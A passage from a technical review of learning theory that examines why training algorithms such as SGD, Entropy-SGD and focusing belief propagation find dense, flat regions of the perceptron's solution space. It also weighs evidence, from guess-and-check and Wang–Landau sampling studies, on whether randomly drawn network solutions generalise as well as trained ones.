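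But when the weights are continuous, typical solutions are not isolated, because there is always some volume of other solutions at any distance from them. SGD and focusing belief propagation also kept working past the local-entropy transition, where the dense regions break up, and they seemed to find solutions almost up to the density at which solutions cease to exist. In the binary version of the problem, no algorithm got past the transition, and focusing belief propagation stopped working right at it. For very negative margins, comparing the algorithms with the transition and the maximum density is less reliable, because the replica estimates of both densities are rougher.

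Baldassi and colleagues expect the difference between binary and continuous weights to be smaller in deep networks, but say this needs more analysis. For now, the claim that algorithms need dense regions is well supported only for binary weights. With continuous weights, dense regions exist and SGD ends up in them when it can, but it can also find solutions without them.

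## Why would unlike algorithms end up in the same regions?

Dense regions hold only a tiny fraction of the binary perceptron's solutions, yet practical algorithms end up in them. Researchers have proposed four main mechanisms that could explain this, or the similar behaviour of ordinary networks. Some algorithms search for dense regions by design. The loss function can favour solutions that have many neighbours. A large step size makes sharp minima unstable, and the random noise in SGD can push the weights out of them. Each mechanism applies to only some algorithms. Together they could explain why different algorithms reach the same kind of region, but not why they would reach the same region.

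### Why equal weighting misses dense regions

Simulated annealing, a standard search method, changes one randomly chosen weight at a time. It keeps every change that doesn't raise a cost $E$, such as the number of misclassified examples, and it keeps a change that raises the cost by $\Delta E$ with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta E}$. The number $\beta$ grows during the run, so harmful changes become rarer. If $\beta$ stayed fixed and the run were long enough, the search would visit each weight setting with probability

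$$P(w)\propto e^{-\beta E(w)} .$$

All solutions have $E=0$, so they are equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the search approaches a uniform draw from them. Gong and Li proved that in the binary perceptron such a draw almost always gives an isolated solution, so even a perfect run of simulated annealing would miss the dense regions.

A real run on a large network usually finds no solution, because local minima trap it first. In 2016, Baldassi and colleagues measured the number of steps needed to fit random labels at $\alpha=0.3$, well below the density at which solutions stop existing. It grew exponentially with the number of weights. With 6,401 weights they solved none of ten problems, and extrapolation from smaller networks gave about three billion steps.

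The difficulty extends beyond annealing. Gong and colleagues cite a proof that no stable algorithm can sample the solutions of the symmetric binary perceptron even approximately uniformly, at any density. Stable algorithms that do find solutions must therefore be much more likely to find some than others.

### Coupled copies of a network

The 2015 calculation of dense regions weighted each solution $w$ by $\mathcal N(w,d)^y$, where $\mathcal N(w,d)$ is the number of solutions at distance $d$ from $w$. When $y$ is a whole number, this weight counts the ways to pick $y$ of those solutions in order, with repeats allowed. Sampling with this weight is therefore equivalent to drawing uniformly from all groups of a central solution and $y$ solutions at distance $d$ from it, then keeping only the central one. For $y=3$, a solution with 10 others at that distance is the centre of 1,000 groups and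 a solution with 100 others is the centre of 1,000,000, so the second is drawn 1,000 times as often.

Baldassi and colleagues put this into a form that algorithms can use. They replaced the fixed distance with a pull of strength $\gamma$ and the requirement of zero errors with the cost $E$:

$$\Phi(w)=\ln\sum_{w'}e^{-\beta E(w')-\gamma\, d(w,w')} .$$

The sum runs over all weight settings $w'$, but only those with few errors and a short distance $d(w,w')$ to the centre contribute much, so $\Phi$ is a smoothed version of local entropy. If each centre has the weight $e^{y\Phi(w)}$, then

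$$e^{y\Phi(w)}=\Big(\sum_{w'}e^{-\beta E(w')-\gamma d(w,w')}\Big)^{y}=\sum_{w^1,\dots,w^y}\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_{a=1}^{y}E(w^a)-\gamma\sum_{a=1}^{y}d(w,w^a)\Big).$$

The second step multiplies out the brackets. A product of $y$ identical sums equals one sum over every combination of $y$ terms, and each combination is a list of $y$ networks. The expression on the right is the weight that simulated annealing would give to $y$ networks trained on the same data, each connected by a spring to a common centre. One can therefore find a point of high local entropy by running several coupled copies of an ordinary algorithm, without counting neighbours.

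Coupling works only if the algorithm has some randomness. The loss is lowest when all $y$ copies sit on a single solution, whether or not that solution is isolated. Noise spreads the copies out, and they can then all have zero error only where many solutions lie close together. The copies can be arranged with zero error in only one way at an isolated solution, but in up to $10^{300y}$ ways in a region of $10^{300}$ solutions.

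### Four algorithms from one formula

The formula's most direct use is in annealing the coupled copies. With three copies on the same problems at $\alpha=0.3$, the number of steps grew only as about $N^{1.7}$. The fitted curve gives roughly 400,000 steps for 6,401 weights, compared with three billion for uncoupled annealing.

Replicated SGD applies the same idea to gradient descent. Pittorino and colleagues write its loss for ordinary continuous weights as

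$$\mathcal L_R=\sum_{a=1}^{y}L(w^a)+\gamma\sum_{a=1}^{y}d(w^a,\bar w),\qquad \bar w=\frac1y\sum_{a=1}^{y}w^a .$$

Each copy takes normal SGD steps on its own batches, and every few steps it also moves towards the average $\bar w$. The pull $\gamma$ starts weak, so the copies explore a large area. It then grows by a factor of 10,000 until the copies collapse to almost a single point. In the 2016 tests, a two-layer network with 1,605 binary weights could memorise about 0.3 random examples per weight with SGD alone, and almost 0.6 with seven coupled copies.

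Focusing belief propagation builds on belief propagation, a method for estimating how often each weight is $+1$ among all solutions. The method passes numbers, called messages, back and forth between the weights and the training examples until the messages stop changing. A message lies between $-1$ and $1$, and a value of 0.2 means a 60% chance that the weight is $+1$. The estimates describe all the solutions together, so rounding each weight to its more likely value may not give a solution.

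The focusing version imagines $y$ coupled copies. Because the copies are identical, their messages are identical too, so the algorithm needs to run only one copy and add a single extra message to each weight. If $m$ is the message that the weight sends to its centre, the message that comes back is

$$m_\star=\tanh\gamma\;\tanh\!\big[(y-1)\tanh^{-1}(m\tanh\gamma)\big].$$

With seven copies and $m=0.2$, the returning message is 0.27 when $\tanh\gamma=0.5$ and 0.84 when $\tanh\gamma$ is close to 1. As the coupling grows, weak messages become strong, and the estimate narrows from all solutions to one dense region. On the same two-layer network, focusing belief propagation found dense regions up to almost 0.6 examples per weight, and whenever it found one, it also found a solution.

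Entropy-SGD uses one explorer in place of several copies. It descends a continuous version of local entropy, whose gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathrm{LE}}(w)=\gamma\,\big(w-\langle w'\rangle\big),$$

where $\langle w'\rangle$ is the average position of an explorer that starts at $w$, follows the loss downhill with added noise, and feels a pull back to $w$. If the low ground extends further on one side, the average lies on that side and $w$ moves there. In practice the explorer takes only a few steps and its added noise is tiny, so most of its randomness comes from the choice of batches. Pittorino and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a rather biased estimate of the average. Entropy-SGD is therefore only a loose implementation of the formula.

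These four algorithms reach dense regions because their designers built them to search for such regions. Two older methods use nearly the same scheme by accident. Reinforced belief propagation, a heuristic that reaches $\alpha\approx0.75$ in the binary perceptron, pulls each weight towards its own current estimate. Baldassi and colleagues showed that it settles on exactly the same messages as the focusing version at infinite coupling, for a matching choice of $y$. Elastic averaging SGD couples several networks to a central one, but its inventors wanted only to spread training over many processors. The formula doesn't explain why single, uncoupled runs of other algorithms, such as the binary perceptron heuristic SBPI, also end in dense regions.

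### The cross-entropy loss

The second mechanism is the loss function. Counting errors treats an example that is barely right the same as one that is right by a wide margin. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, doesn't. For a network with two possible answers, it can be written as

$$f_g(x)=\frac{1}{2g}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-2gx}\big),$$

where $x$ measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary and $g$ controls how quickly the penalty fades. At $g=1$ the penalty is 0.35 for $x=0$, 0.16 for $x=0.5$ and 0.06 for $x=1$. Training therefore continues to push examples away from the boundary after it has classified them all correctly. In the binary perceptron, solutions with large margins have the most neighbours, so this push should also lead to dense regions.

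Baldassi, Pittorino and Zecchina (2019), in *Shaping the learning landscape in neural networks around wide flat minima*, tested this by using a replica calculation to count the zero-error solutions around typical minimisers of the cross-entropy in the binary perceptron. At $\alpha=0.4$ with $g=1$ or $2$, the local entropy at short distances was almost at its ceiling. At a distance of 2% of the weights, it was about 0.0012 below the ceiling for the best value of $g$ and 0.054 below in the limit of infinite $g$. In a network of 10,000 weights, about one setting in 160,000 at that distance is therefore a solution for the best $g$, compared with about one in $10^{234}$ for infinite $g$.

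The result depends on $g$. As $g$ grows, $f_g(x)$ approaches $\max(-x,0)$, so all solutions again have the same loss of zero and the isolated ones dominate. When $g$ is very small, the penalty is almost linear, and a large margin on one example can offset an error on another. The useful range of $g$ also changes with the amount of data. At $\alpha=0.6$, the minimisers had no other solutions nearby at $g=1$ but were densely surrounded by them at $g=3$.

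Simulated annealing is a good check because it has no built-in search for dense regions. Baldassi and colleagues found that it got stuck at many errors when it minimised the error count. When it minimised cross-entropy instead, it succeeded up to fairly high densities and did only slightly worse than annealing on local entropy. The cross-entropy mechanism covers any algorithm that minimises cross-entropy with a suitable $g$, but not SBPI, focusing belief propagation and other methods that work on the errors directly.

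With continuous weights, $g$ is not usually set separately. Doubling all the weights of a single-layer network doubles every $x$, which has the same effect on the minimiser as doubling $g$. The size of the weights normally grows during training, so $g$ effectively rises, at a speed that depends on the starting weights and the algorithm.

To see how much this matters, Baldassi and colleagues gave the same ten sets of 1,000 random examples to five training procedures. The network had 999 continuous weights and nine hidden units, each with its own inputs, and the output was a majority vote. All five procedures fitted the data, but they ended in regions of very different density. From the densest surroundings to the sparsest, the order was:

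1. focusing belief propagation;
2. least-action learning with 20 coupled copies;
3. SGD on cross-entropy, with $g$ rising slowly;
4. SGD on cross-entropy, with $g$ large from the start;
5. least-action learning, a method that corrects each error by adjusting the hidden unit that is easiest to fix.

The four procedures other than focusing belief propagation came out in the same order on a small task with real images, telling dresses from coats. Least-action learning solved the random problems quickly and at higher densities than SGD could, but its solutions lay in very narrow regions. So not all efficient algorithms end up in the widest regions, at least when the weights are continuous. This agrees with results for the perceptron with a negative margin, where SGD and focusing belief propagation could find solutions even after the dense regions had broken up.

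The loss also can't lead training to dense regions if the network has none. Baldassi and colleagues examined the parity machine, whose output is the product of the hidden units' outputs instead of their majority vote. They calculated that at any distance from a solution, however short, the share of weight settings that are solutions is at most about $2^{-\alpha N}$, so the network has solutions but no wide flat minima.

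### Step size

The third mechanism applies to gradient descent with a fixed step size $\eta$. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $\lambda$, the loss in one direction is $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the bottom. The slope is $\lambda x$, so one step gives

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\lambda x_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,x_t .$$

The distance shrinks only if $|1-\eta\lambda|<1$, which requires $\lambda<2/\eta$. For a step size of 0.1 the limit is 20. Starting from a distance of 0.01, gradient descent does the following:

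| Curvature $\lambda$ | Factor per step, $1-0.1\lambda$ | Distance after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.5 | 0.00000001 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.0012 |
| 20 | −1 | 0.01 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 0.067 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 33 |

Above the limit, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In the quadratic model, the distance from the minimum grows forever, but in a real network it grows only until the weights leave the area where the quadratic formula holds, and they may then settle somewhere flatter. With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so a minimum is stable only if the Hessian's largest eigenvalue there is below $2/\eta$.

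This caps curvature but does not necessarily reduce it. As Huang and Deng describe, the largest eigenvalue usually rises during full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step. It stops rising at about $2/\eta$, a regime called the edge of stability. The same algorithm may therefore finish with a largest eigenvalue near 20 when the step is 0.1 and near 200 when the step is 0.01.

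The ceiling also does little to determine a minimum's volume, because it only keeps every eigenvalue below the same maximum. Suppose two minima each have a largest eigenvalue of 19, so gradient descent with a step of 0.1 is stable at both. If 1,000 of the other eigenvalues are 10 at the first minimum and 0.1 at the second, and the rest are equal, the second valley is ten times as wide in those 1,000 directions and its volume is about $10^{1000}$ times larger.

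The limit doesn't apply to every gradient method either. Newton's method divides its step in each direction by the curvature in that direction, so it reaches the bottom of the quadratic valley in one step, however steep the sides are. L-BFGS approximates this behaviour, so it has no fixed limit of $2/\eta$. The argument doesn't apply to simulated annealing or belief propagation, because they take no gradient steps.

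### Gradient noise

Because SGD uses random batches, each step contains an error, and this error is larger in some directions than in others. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, calculated its covariance matrix. For batches of $b$ examples out of $n$, near a minimum, it is approximately

$$C\approx\frac1b\Big(1-\frac bn\Big)H ,$$

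where $H$ is the Hessian. The noise is therefore stronger along steep directions and with smaller batches.

The one-dimensional valley shows why the match with the Hessian matters. Suppose the noise in the slope has variance $v$. After many steps, the distance from the bottom settles into a random spread around zero, and the average height above the bottom is

$$h=\frac{\eta v}{2(2-\eta\lambda)} .$$

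At a step size of 0.1, $h$ is 1.9 times larger in a valley of curvature 10 than in one of curvature 1 if the noise is equally strong in both. If $v$ is proportional to the curvature, as in SGD, $h$ is 19 times larger. So if both valleys have walls of the same height, SGD will escape from the steep one far more readily than from the flat one. The difference would be much smaller if the noise were equally strong in both.

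*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the 2026 study that found separate endpoints for runs from one starting point, tested whether SGD moves between valleys in this way. The researchers trained a network on handwritten digits, copied it at various moments, and continued training each copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without batch noise, each copy settled into whichever valley SGD was in when the copy was made. Later copies ended in flatter valleys, so SGD had moved from sharper to flatter ones. Copies made after a certain point all misclassified nearly the same test images, which means SGD had stopped changing valleys. In most settings, it had stopped by the time the network first classified every training example correctly.

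They attribute the stop to valleys becoming flatter as training goes on. Noise is weaker in flatter valleys, and the barriers between valleys also grow, so escapes become rare. Stronger noise, from larger steps or smaller batches, delayed the stop and led to flatter final solutions.

The noise doesn't favour flatness in every case, however. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, start from the result that SGD with a small step size approximately minimises

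$$L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb E_{B}\big\|\nabla L_B(\theta)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on a batch $B$. Among minima with equal loss, SGD will therefore end at the one where the batch gradients fluctuate least, and that isn't always the flattest.

An exact analysis of deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, found that the minimum SGD selects depends on the random noise in the correct answers. When every output has the same amount of noise, SGD selects the flattest minimum, with sharpness measured as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. When the noise is uneven across outputs, SGD selects a sharper minimum, and there is no upper limit to how sharp it can be.

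For example, when a two-layer network has to copy two inputs of unit variance to two outputs with equal noise, their formula gives a sharpness of 8, the lowest possible. If one output has ten times less noise than the other, the sharpness is about 19, and if it has a hundred times less, about 146. The sharpness rises because the second-layer weights that feed the less noisy output can grow without adding much to the fluctuations, and large weights make the loss steeper.

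The 2018 argument can fail with a squared-error loss, because the noise then matches the Hessian only if all outputs are equally noisy. Xu and colleagues also found that ordinary nonlinear networks, including transformers, the type behind language models, reached sharper final solutions when the noise in the labels was more uneven. Switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening, so batch noise was its cause.

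The gradient-noise explanation thus applies to SGD with small batches, but whether the noise leads to flat minima depends on the data. If a network can fit every example exactly, the noise also acts only for a limited time. Under squared error, once the network fits every example, each example's gradient is zero, and so is the noise.

### The same kind of region or the same region

The four mechanisms act on different properties of a solution:

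| Mechanism | Algorithms it covers | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled copies | Focusing belief propagation, replicated annealing and SGD, Entropy-SGD | Many solutions within a chosen distance |
| Cross-entropy | Any algorithm that minimises it, with a suitable $g$ | Large margins |
| Step size | Gradient descent with a fixed step | Largest curvature below $2/\eta$ |
| Gradient noise | SGD with small batches | Small fluctuations between batches |

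In the binary perceptron, the first two properties largely go together, because solutions with large margins have the highest local entropy. In other models, a solution can have one property without the others, as in the noisy linear networks.

The theorem by Gong and colleagues on stable algorithms covers more methods but has a weaker conclusion. It applies to any stable algorithm that reliably solves the binary perceptron, whatever its loss function or step rule, but it shows only that the algorithm doesn't end at an isolated solution. A solution counts as not isolated if just one other solution differs from it in only a small fraction of the weights, so the theorem doesn't show that the algorithm reaches a dense region.

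Even if every algorithm reached a dense region, there could be many such regions. In the replica calculation for the perceptron, the assumption that there is a single densest region fails when the density of examples is high or the coupling is strong, which implies that there are several. Baldassi and colleagues ran focusing belief propagation on perceptrons with 1,001 weights at $\alpha=0.6$ and tracked the average overlap between the algorithm's copies of the network as the coupling grew. The overlap started near the value expected for solutions in different regions and ended at the value for solutions in the same region, so the algorithm had settled in one of several regions, and nothing in the theory implies that another algorithm would settle in the same one.

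Hidden layers are a further source of duplicates. Five interchangeable hidden units have $5!=120$ possible orderings, so every dense region generally has 119 equally dense counterparts elsewhere in weight space.

Two solutions in one connected region can also be far apart. In the cluster described in Abbe, Li and Sly's *Binary perceptron* (2021), some pairs of solutions differ in nearly all their weights, whereas two random settings of the weights differ in about half.

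The evidence on SGD noise supports the same conclusion. In the 2026 experiments on handwritten digits, SGD ran 20 times from the same starting weights for each combination of step size and batch size. Stronger noise gave flatter solutions on average, but it also left them further apart, even though noise was supposed to bring runs together in flat regions.

*Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* reports a link between margin and distance for the binary perceptron. This link is still the best theoretical reason to expect different algorithms to find nearby solutions. A direct test would be to run several algorithms on the same training examples and count the weights that differ between their solutions.

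The test should use random labels, because students trained on a teacher's labels may be close to each other simply because each is close to the teacher. If two students each differ from the teacher in 5% of their weights, they can't differ from each other in more than 10%, whether or not dense regions played any part. The baseline should be pairs of typical solutions instead of pairs of random weight settings, because typical solutions to the same data already resemble one another.

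No published experiment seems to have measured the distances between the solutions that different algorithms find in the perceptron. Baldassi and colleagues came closest when they compared five training procedures on the same ten data sets, but they measured the surroundings of each solution instead. For binary weights, *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023) likewise describes numerical studies that found a dense region around each solution that efficient heuristics return. The claim that different algorithms reach nearby solutions in the perceptron therefore rests on indirect evidence from measurements of density around single solutions and a calculated link between margin and distance.

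## Do networks that generalise fill most of the low-loss volume?

According to the volume hypothesis, different algorithms find similar networks because most solutions generalise. In the binary perceptron, by contrast, only a tiny minority do. Tests on neural networks partly support the hypothesis. Randomly drawn solutions do far better than chance and improve as the training set grows, but gradient descent does better still in most tests.

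### Versions of the hypothesis

Definitions of the hypothesis differ between researchers, and Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, add two more. The strong one says that training draws weights from a Bayesian posterior,

$$P(\theta)\propto\rho(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)},$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of the random starting weights and $L$ is the loss. They think this is probably false for real networks. In the weaker version, the chance of ending in a given low-loss basin is proportional to the basin's volume, but the optimizer may prefer some points within a basin to others.

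If training samples strictly by volume, as the strong version claims, a trained network should on average do exactly as well as a randomly drawn solution, so any gap between them counts against that version. The basin version allows a gap, because the optimizer may pick better points within each basin.

Volume also depends on how one measures it. Scherlis and Belrose found regions of infinite volume because changing continuous weights in some directions has no effect on the network. In a network that reads small images of digits, for example, some pixels are never used, so their weights can take any value. Researchers therefore restrict the weights to a fixed range or weight each point by the distribution used to initialise the network.

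### Guess and check

The most direct test, called guess and check, is to draw weights at random until they fit the training data. It samples solutions fairly because it never adjusts the weights to improve the fit.

The method is practical only for very small data sets because it needs so many attempts. A random guesser with two possible answers gets $n$ examples right with probability $2^{-n}$, so it needs about four billion attempts for 32 examples. With ten possible answers and 30 examples, it needs about $10^{30}$. Real networks deviate from these figures, but the number of attempts still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

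Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, reported that two gradient-free methods, guess-and-check and Pattern Search, reached test accuracy comparable to SGD on small training sets. They concluded that the choice of optimizer matters little and that the shape of the loss landscape accounts for most of the generalisation.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this agreement to the starting weights Chiang et al. used for SGD. They used each method to produce 2,000 small image networks that correctly classified all 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights of Chiang et al., drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check reached 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check hardly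 changed.

The networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number scales the network's outputs but leaves its decisions unchanged, so the scale doesn't affect guess and check. It does affect SGD. As soon as a network with large weights gets every training example right, its large outputs make the cross-entropy loss and its gradient nearly zero, and training stalls with the examples still close to the decision boundary. A large $g$ in the cross-entropy of the binary perceptron has the same effect.

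Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training images perfectly, but SGD improved nearly all of them on new images, and they ended up about as good as networks trained in the ordinary way. SGD therefore moves from typical solutions to better ones, at least with so little data.

The two groups also disagreed about width. Chiang et al. had found that, among random networks with similar loss, wider ones generalise better. But scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that fits its data lowers its loss, so the comparison needs a correction for scale. Chiang et al. divided each network's output by the product of the sizes of its weight matrices. Peleg and Hein argued that this correction isn't comparable across widths, and divided instead by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input. With their correction,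 the trend reversed. The average accuracy of random networks, which needs no correction, stayed about the same as width increased, and so did the probability that a random network fits the data, while networks trained with SGD improved.

### Wang–Landau sampling

To handle more data, Pakman and colleagues replaced guessing with Wang and Landau's 2001 method for counting the states of a physical system at each energy. They used it to estimate $g(A,Q)$, the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$, in networks whose weights are each $+1$ or $-1$.

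An ordinary random walk through weight space would practically never find a solution. The Wang–Landau walk is more likely to accept moves to rare combinations of $A$ and $Q$, so it visits all combinations about equally often. It works as follows:

1. Set every estimate $g(A,Q)$ to 1, set a factor $f$ to $e\approx2.718$, and start a count of visits to each pair $(A,Q)$.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
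3. Accept the change with probability $\min\big(1,\;g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$. Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by $f$ and add one to its visit count.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the visits are nearly even, for example until the least visited pair has at least 80% of the average count.
6. Replace $f$ by $\sqrt f$, reset the visit counts and return to step 2. Stop when $\ln f$ is below a small threshold, here $2^{-17}$.

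Suppose we currently estimate that $10^{300}$ times as many solutions have 75% test accuracy as have 85%. The walk always accepts a move from the first group to the second, but accepts the reverse with probability $10^{-300}$. If the estimate for some pair is too low, the walk visits that pair too often and step 4 raises the estimate. The final values of $g$ give only relative numbers of solutions, which is enough to find the test accuracy that most solutions have.

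Pakman and colleagues ran several walks at once, each restricted to its own range of test accuracies, and let walks with overlapping ranges swap networks. They tracked only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies in a ten-point window around the peak. The largest run still took 645 hours.

Among networks with no training errors, the number of solutions peaks at a particular test accuracy and falls very quickly on either side, so a random draw would almost certainly land near the peak. The table compares the accuracy at the peak with that of trained networks, all with 75,958 parameters. The data are MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Both have ten classes, so guessing gets 10% right.

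| Data | Training examples | Random solution | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% | 76.4% |

With 30 MNIST examples, SGD outperforms random solutions by 27 percentage points, but with 600 the gap is less than 7. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce, and that the effect of volume emerges with more data.

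The trend is less regular than that summary suggests. The experiments covered three networks on two data sets with both training methods, for twelve comparisons in total. The advantage of training shrank in all twelve between 30 and 300 examples, but grew again in four of them between 300 and 600.

A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods improve. On MNIST, random solutions make 1.7 times as many mistakes as full-batch gradient descent at 30 examples, 2.0 times as many at 300 and 2.2 times as many at 600, so by this measure the advantage of full-batch training grows with the data. On Fashion-MNIST it shrinks, from 1.7 to 1.4. SGD comes closer to random sampling on MNIST partly because it does worse than full-batch training there, so this convergence is not clear evidence that typical solutions are approaching the best that training can do.

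### Narrow networks

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025) provides the strongest evidence for the volume hypothesis. Yang, Zhang and colleagues combined the Wang–Landau idea with molecular dynamics, a method for simulating moving particles, to study continuous weights. They estimated the volume of weight settings for each combination of training loss and test performance, on four tasks and in networks with up to a million parameters. At low training loss, the test performance with the most volume was often as good as that of carefully tuned SGD, and sometimes better.

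This seems to directly contradict Peleg and Hein. Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of data, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and Yang and colleagues used many more. But Pakman and colleagues' own experiments stop at 600 examples, where training still beat random solutions in every comparison, so they don't show that the gap closes with more data.

The advantage of high-volume solutions also seems to depend on network width. Yang and colleagues found it more pronounced in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues found that it disappeared in one example once the network was wide enough. One possible reason is that a narrow network has fewer spare weights, so fitting the data rules out a larger share of the solutions that generalise poorly. Modern networks usually have many spare weights, so the narrow networks that best support the hypothesis are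 not typical of them.

Two later papers by the same authors make stronger claims. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), the journal version, presents the result as a thermodynamic explanation of why networks generalise. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports a stronger advantage in grokking, where a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. It suggests that gradient-based training can "cool" a network too quickly and trap it in a poor minimum, so that a random solution at the same loss would generalise better.

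### Simplicity bias

Randomly sampled solutions perform better than chance on unseen data even with 30 training examples, although the sampling does not select for generalisation. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, meaning that far more weight settings encode simple functions than complex ones.

A small example shows how this happens. A network multiplies its input by two weights, $f(x)=abx$, where $a$ and $b$ can each be $-1$, $0$ or $1$. Of the nine settings, five give $f(x)=0$, two give $x$ and two give $-x$. The simplest function, which ignores its input, therefore takes up more than half of the weight space. With three weights multiplied together, it takes up 19 of the 27 settings, or 70%.

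Simplicity bias leads to a short argument for why random solutions should generalise. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all weight settings compute exactly the right function, so they fit any training set. A network with a true error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. On average, then,

$$\frac{\text{bad solutions}}{\text{perfect solutions}}\le\frac{e^{-\varepsilon n}}{p},$$

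and bad solutions are a minority once $n$ is larger than $\ln(1/p)/\varepsilon$. If $p$ is $10^{-1000}$ and $\varepsilon$ is 10%, this takes about 23,000 examples. With 30,000, perfect solutions outnumber the bad ones by a factor of about $10^{303}$. The total number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge network can generalise if $p$ isn't too small.

Buzaglo and colleagues showed in 2024 that $p$ can be large enough when a small network can compute the right function. A small network with $w$ units per layer can sit inside a larger one with $W$ units per layer. The extra units don't change the small network's output if the weights from them into the small network are zero, and the weights into the extra units can take any value. With $w=10$ and $W=1{,}000$, only about 10,000 of the million weights in each layer need to be fixed, so an enormous number of large networks compute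 the same function as the small one.

Their argument requires weights from a finite list of values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended it to continuous weights in a bounded range, where the weights must stay close to the right values without matching them exactly. If a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ explains the data, a random solution of width $W$ and depth $D$ has an error rate of at most about

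$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

up to constants and logarithms. They call random selection the dumbest possible learning rule, and the theorem shows that it can generalise without any help from an optimizer. The guarantee is weak for networks of realistic size, though. With $w=10$, $d=2$, $W=1{,}000$ and $D=10$, it says nothing until there are more than 200,000 examples. That is far fewer than the network's nine million weights but more than three times the size of the full MNIST training set.

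Madhow and Wang also showed that a random solution can generalise when some training labels are wrong. With enough data, their bound on the error approaches roughly $W\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of wrong labels, so the bound is useful only if fewer than about one label in $W$ is wrong. These bounds are worst-case guarantees, and random solutions may do much better.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) draws on this work to argue that random search tends to find solutions equivalent to narrow networks. Pakman and colleagues go further and argue that volume is only a consequence of simplicity bias. Whether a solution generalises depends on the rule that produces new data, which the training set doesn't determine. Two rules can agree on all 30 training images and disagree on everything else, so solutions that generalise under one rule would fail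 under the other. In their view, the claim that good solutions fill most of the volume is therefore circular or ill-defined, whereas simplicity bias is a property of the network itself.

This objection is right that volume alone doesn't explain generalisation. With random labels, for instance, typical solutions have no better than chance accuracy on new examples, however much volume they fill. But simplicity bias doesn't rule out a role for the optimizer. A random draw already includes the architecture's full simplicity bias, and trained networks did better than random draws in the tests of Peleg and Hein and in every comparison that Pakman and colleagues made. Something other than simplicity bias must therefore explain why SGD does better, even though simplicity bias explains why random draws do well.

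### Where typical solutions are poor

Simplicity bias relies on many weight settings computing the same function. A linear classifier, which outputs the sign of a weighted sum, lacks this redundancy because every direction of the weight vector gives a different function. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) worked out what a linear classifier's typical solutions look like.

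They studied, among other cases, data from two round clouds of points, one per class, on opposite sides of the origin. They proved that when the number of examples is a small enough fraction of the number of dimensions, all but an exponentially small share of solutions have nearly the same test error. Gradient descent and a method based on linear programming both had lower error than this typical value over a wide range of settings, so solutions as good as the ones these methods find are very rare.

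A simplified calculation shows how rare classifiers that generalise can be. Suppose there are 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, and each cloud's centre is five standard deviations from the origin. Let $x$ be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's direction and the ideal direction. For small $x$, the share of directions with cosine $x$ falls like $e^{-10{,}000x^2/2}$, and each fits all 100 examples with probability $\Phi(5x)^{100}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal number is below $z$. The product peaks at $x\approx0.035$, so a typical solution is almost at right angles to the ideal direction. Its error on new points is about 43%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

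A simple algorithm immediately finds a much better solution. If we reverse the sign of every example from one class and average all 100 examples, the result also fits the training data, and its error is about 1.3%. By the same calculation, only about one solution in $10^{458}$ is that good. Averaging works because it keeps what the examples have in common and cancels much of their noise.

Chen and El Alaoui confirmed a conjecture by Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney that the error of random solutions concentrates around one value. Theisen and his colleagues had concluded that good solutions are abundant, but they assumed that the distance between the two clouds grows with the number of dimensions. The two results are compatible because typical solutions improve as the clouds move apart or the number of examples grows. The quality of a typical solution therefore depends on the problem as well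 as the network.

Its dependence on the network's shape is also unsettled. In 2025, theorists proved that in matrix factorization, where the network is a product of weight matrices, guess and check generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as their number grows. The width result seems to be the first proof that guess and check can be inferior to gradient descent. Experiments on ordinary networks don't show the same pattern:

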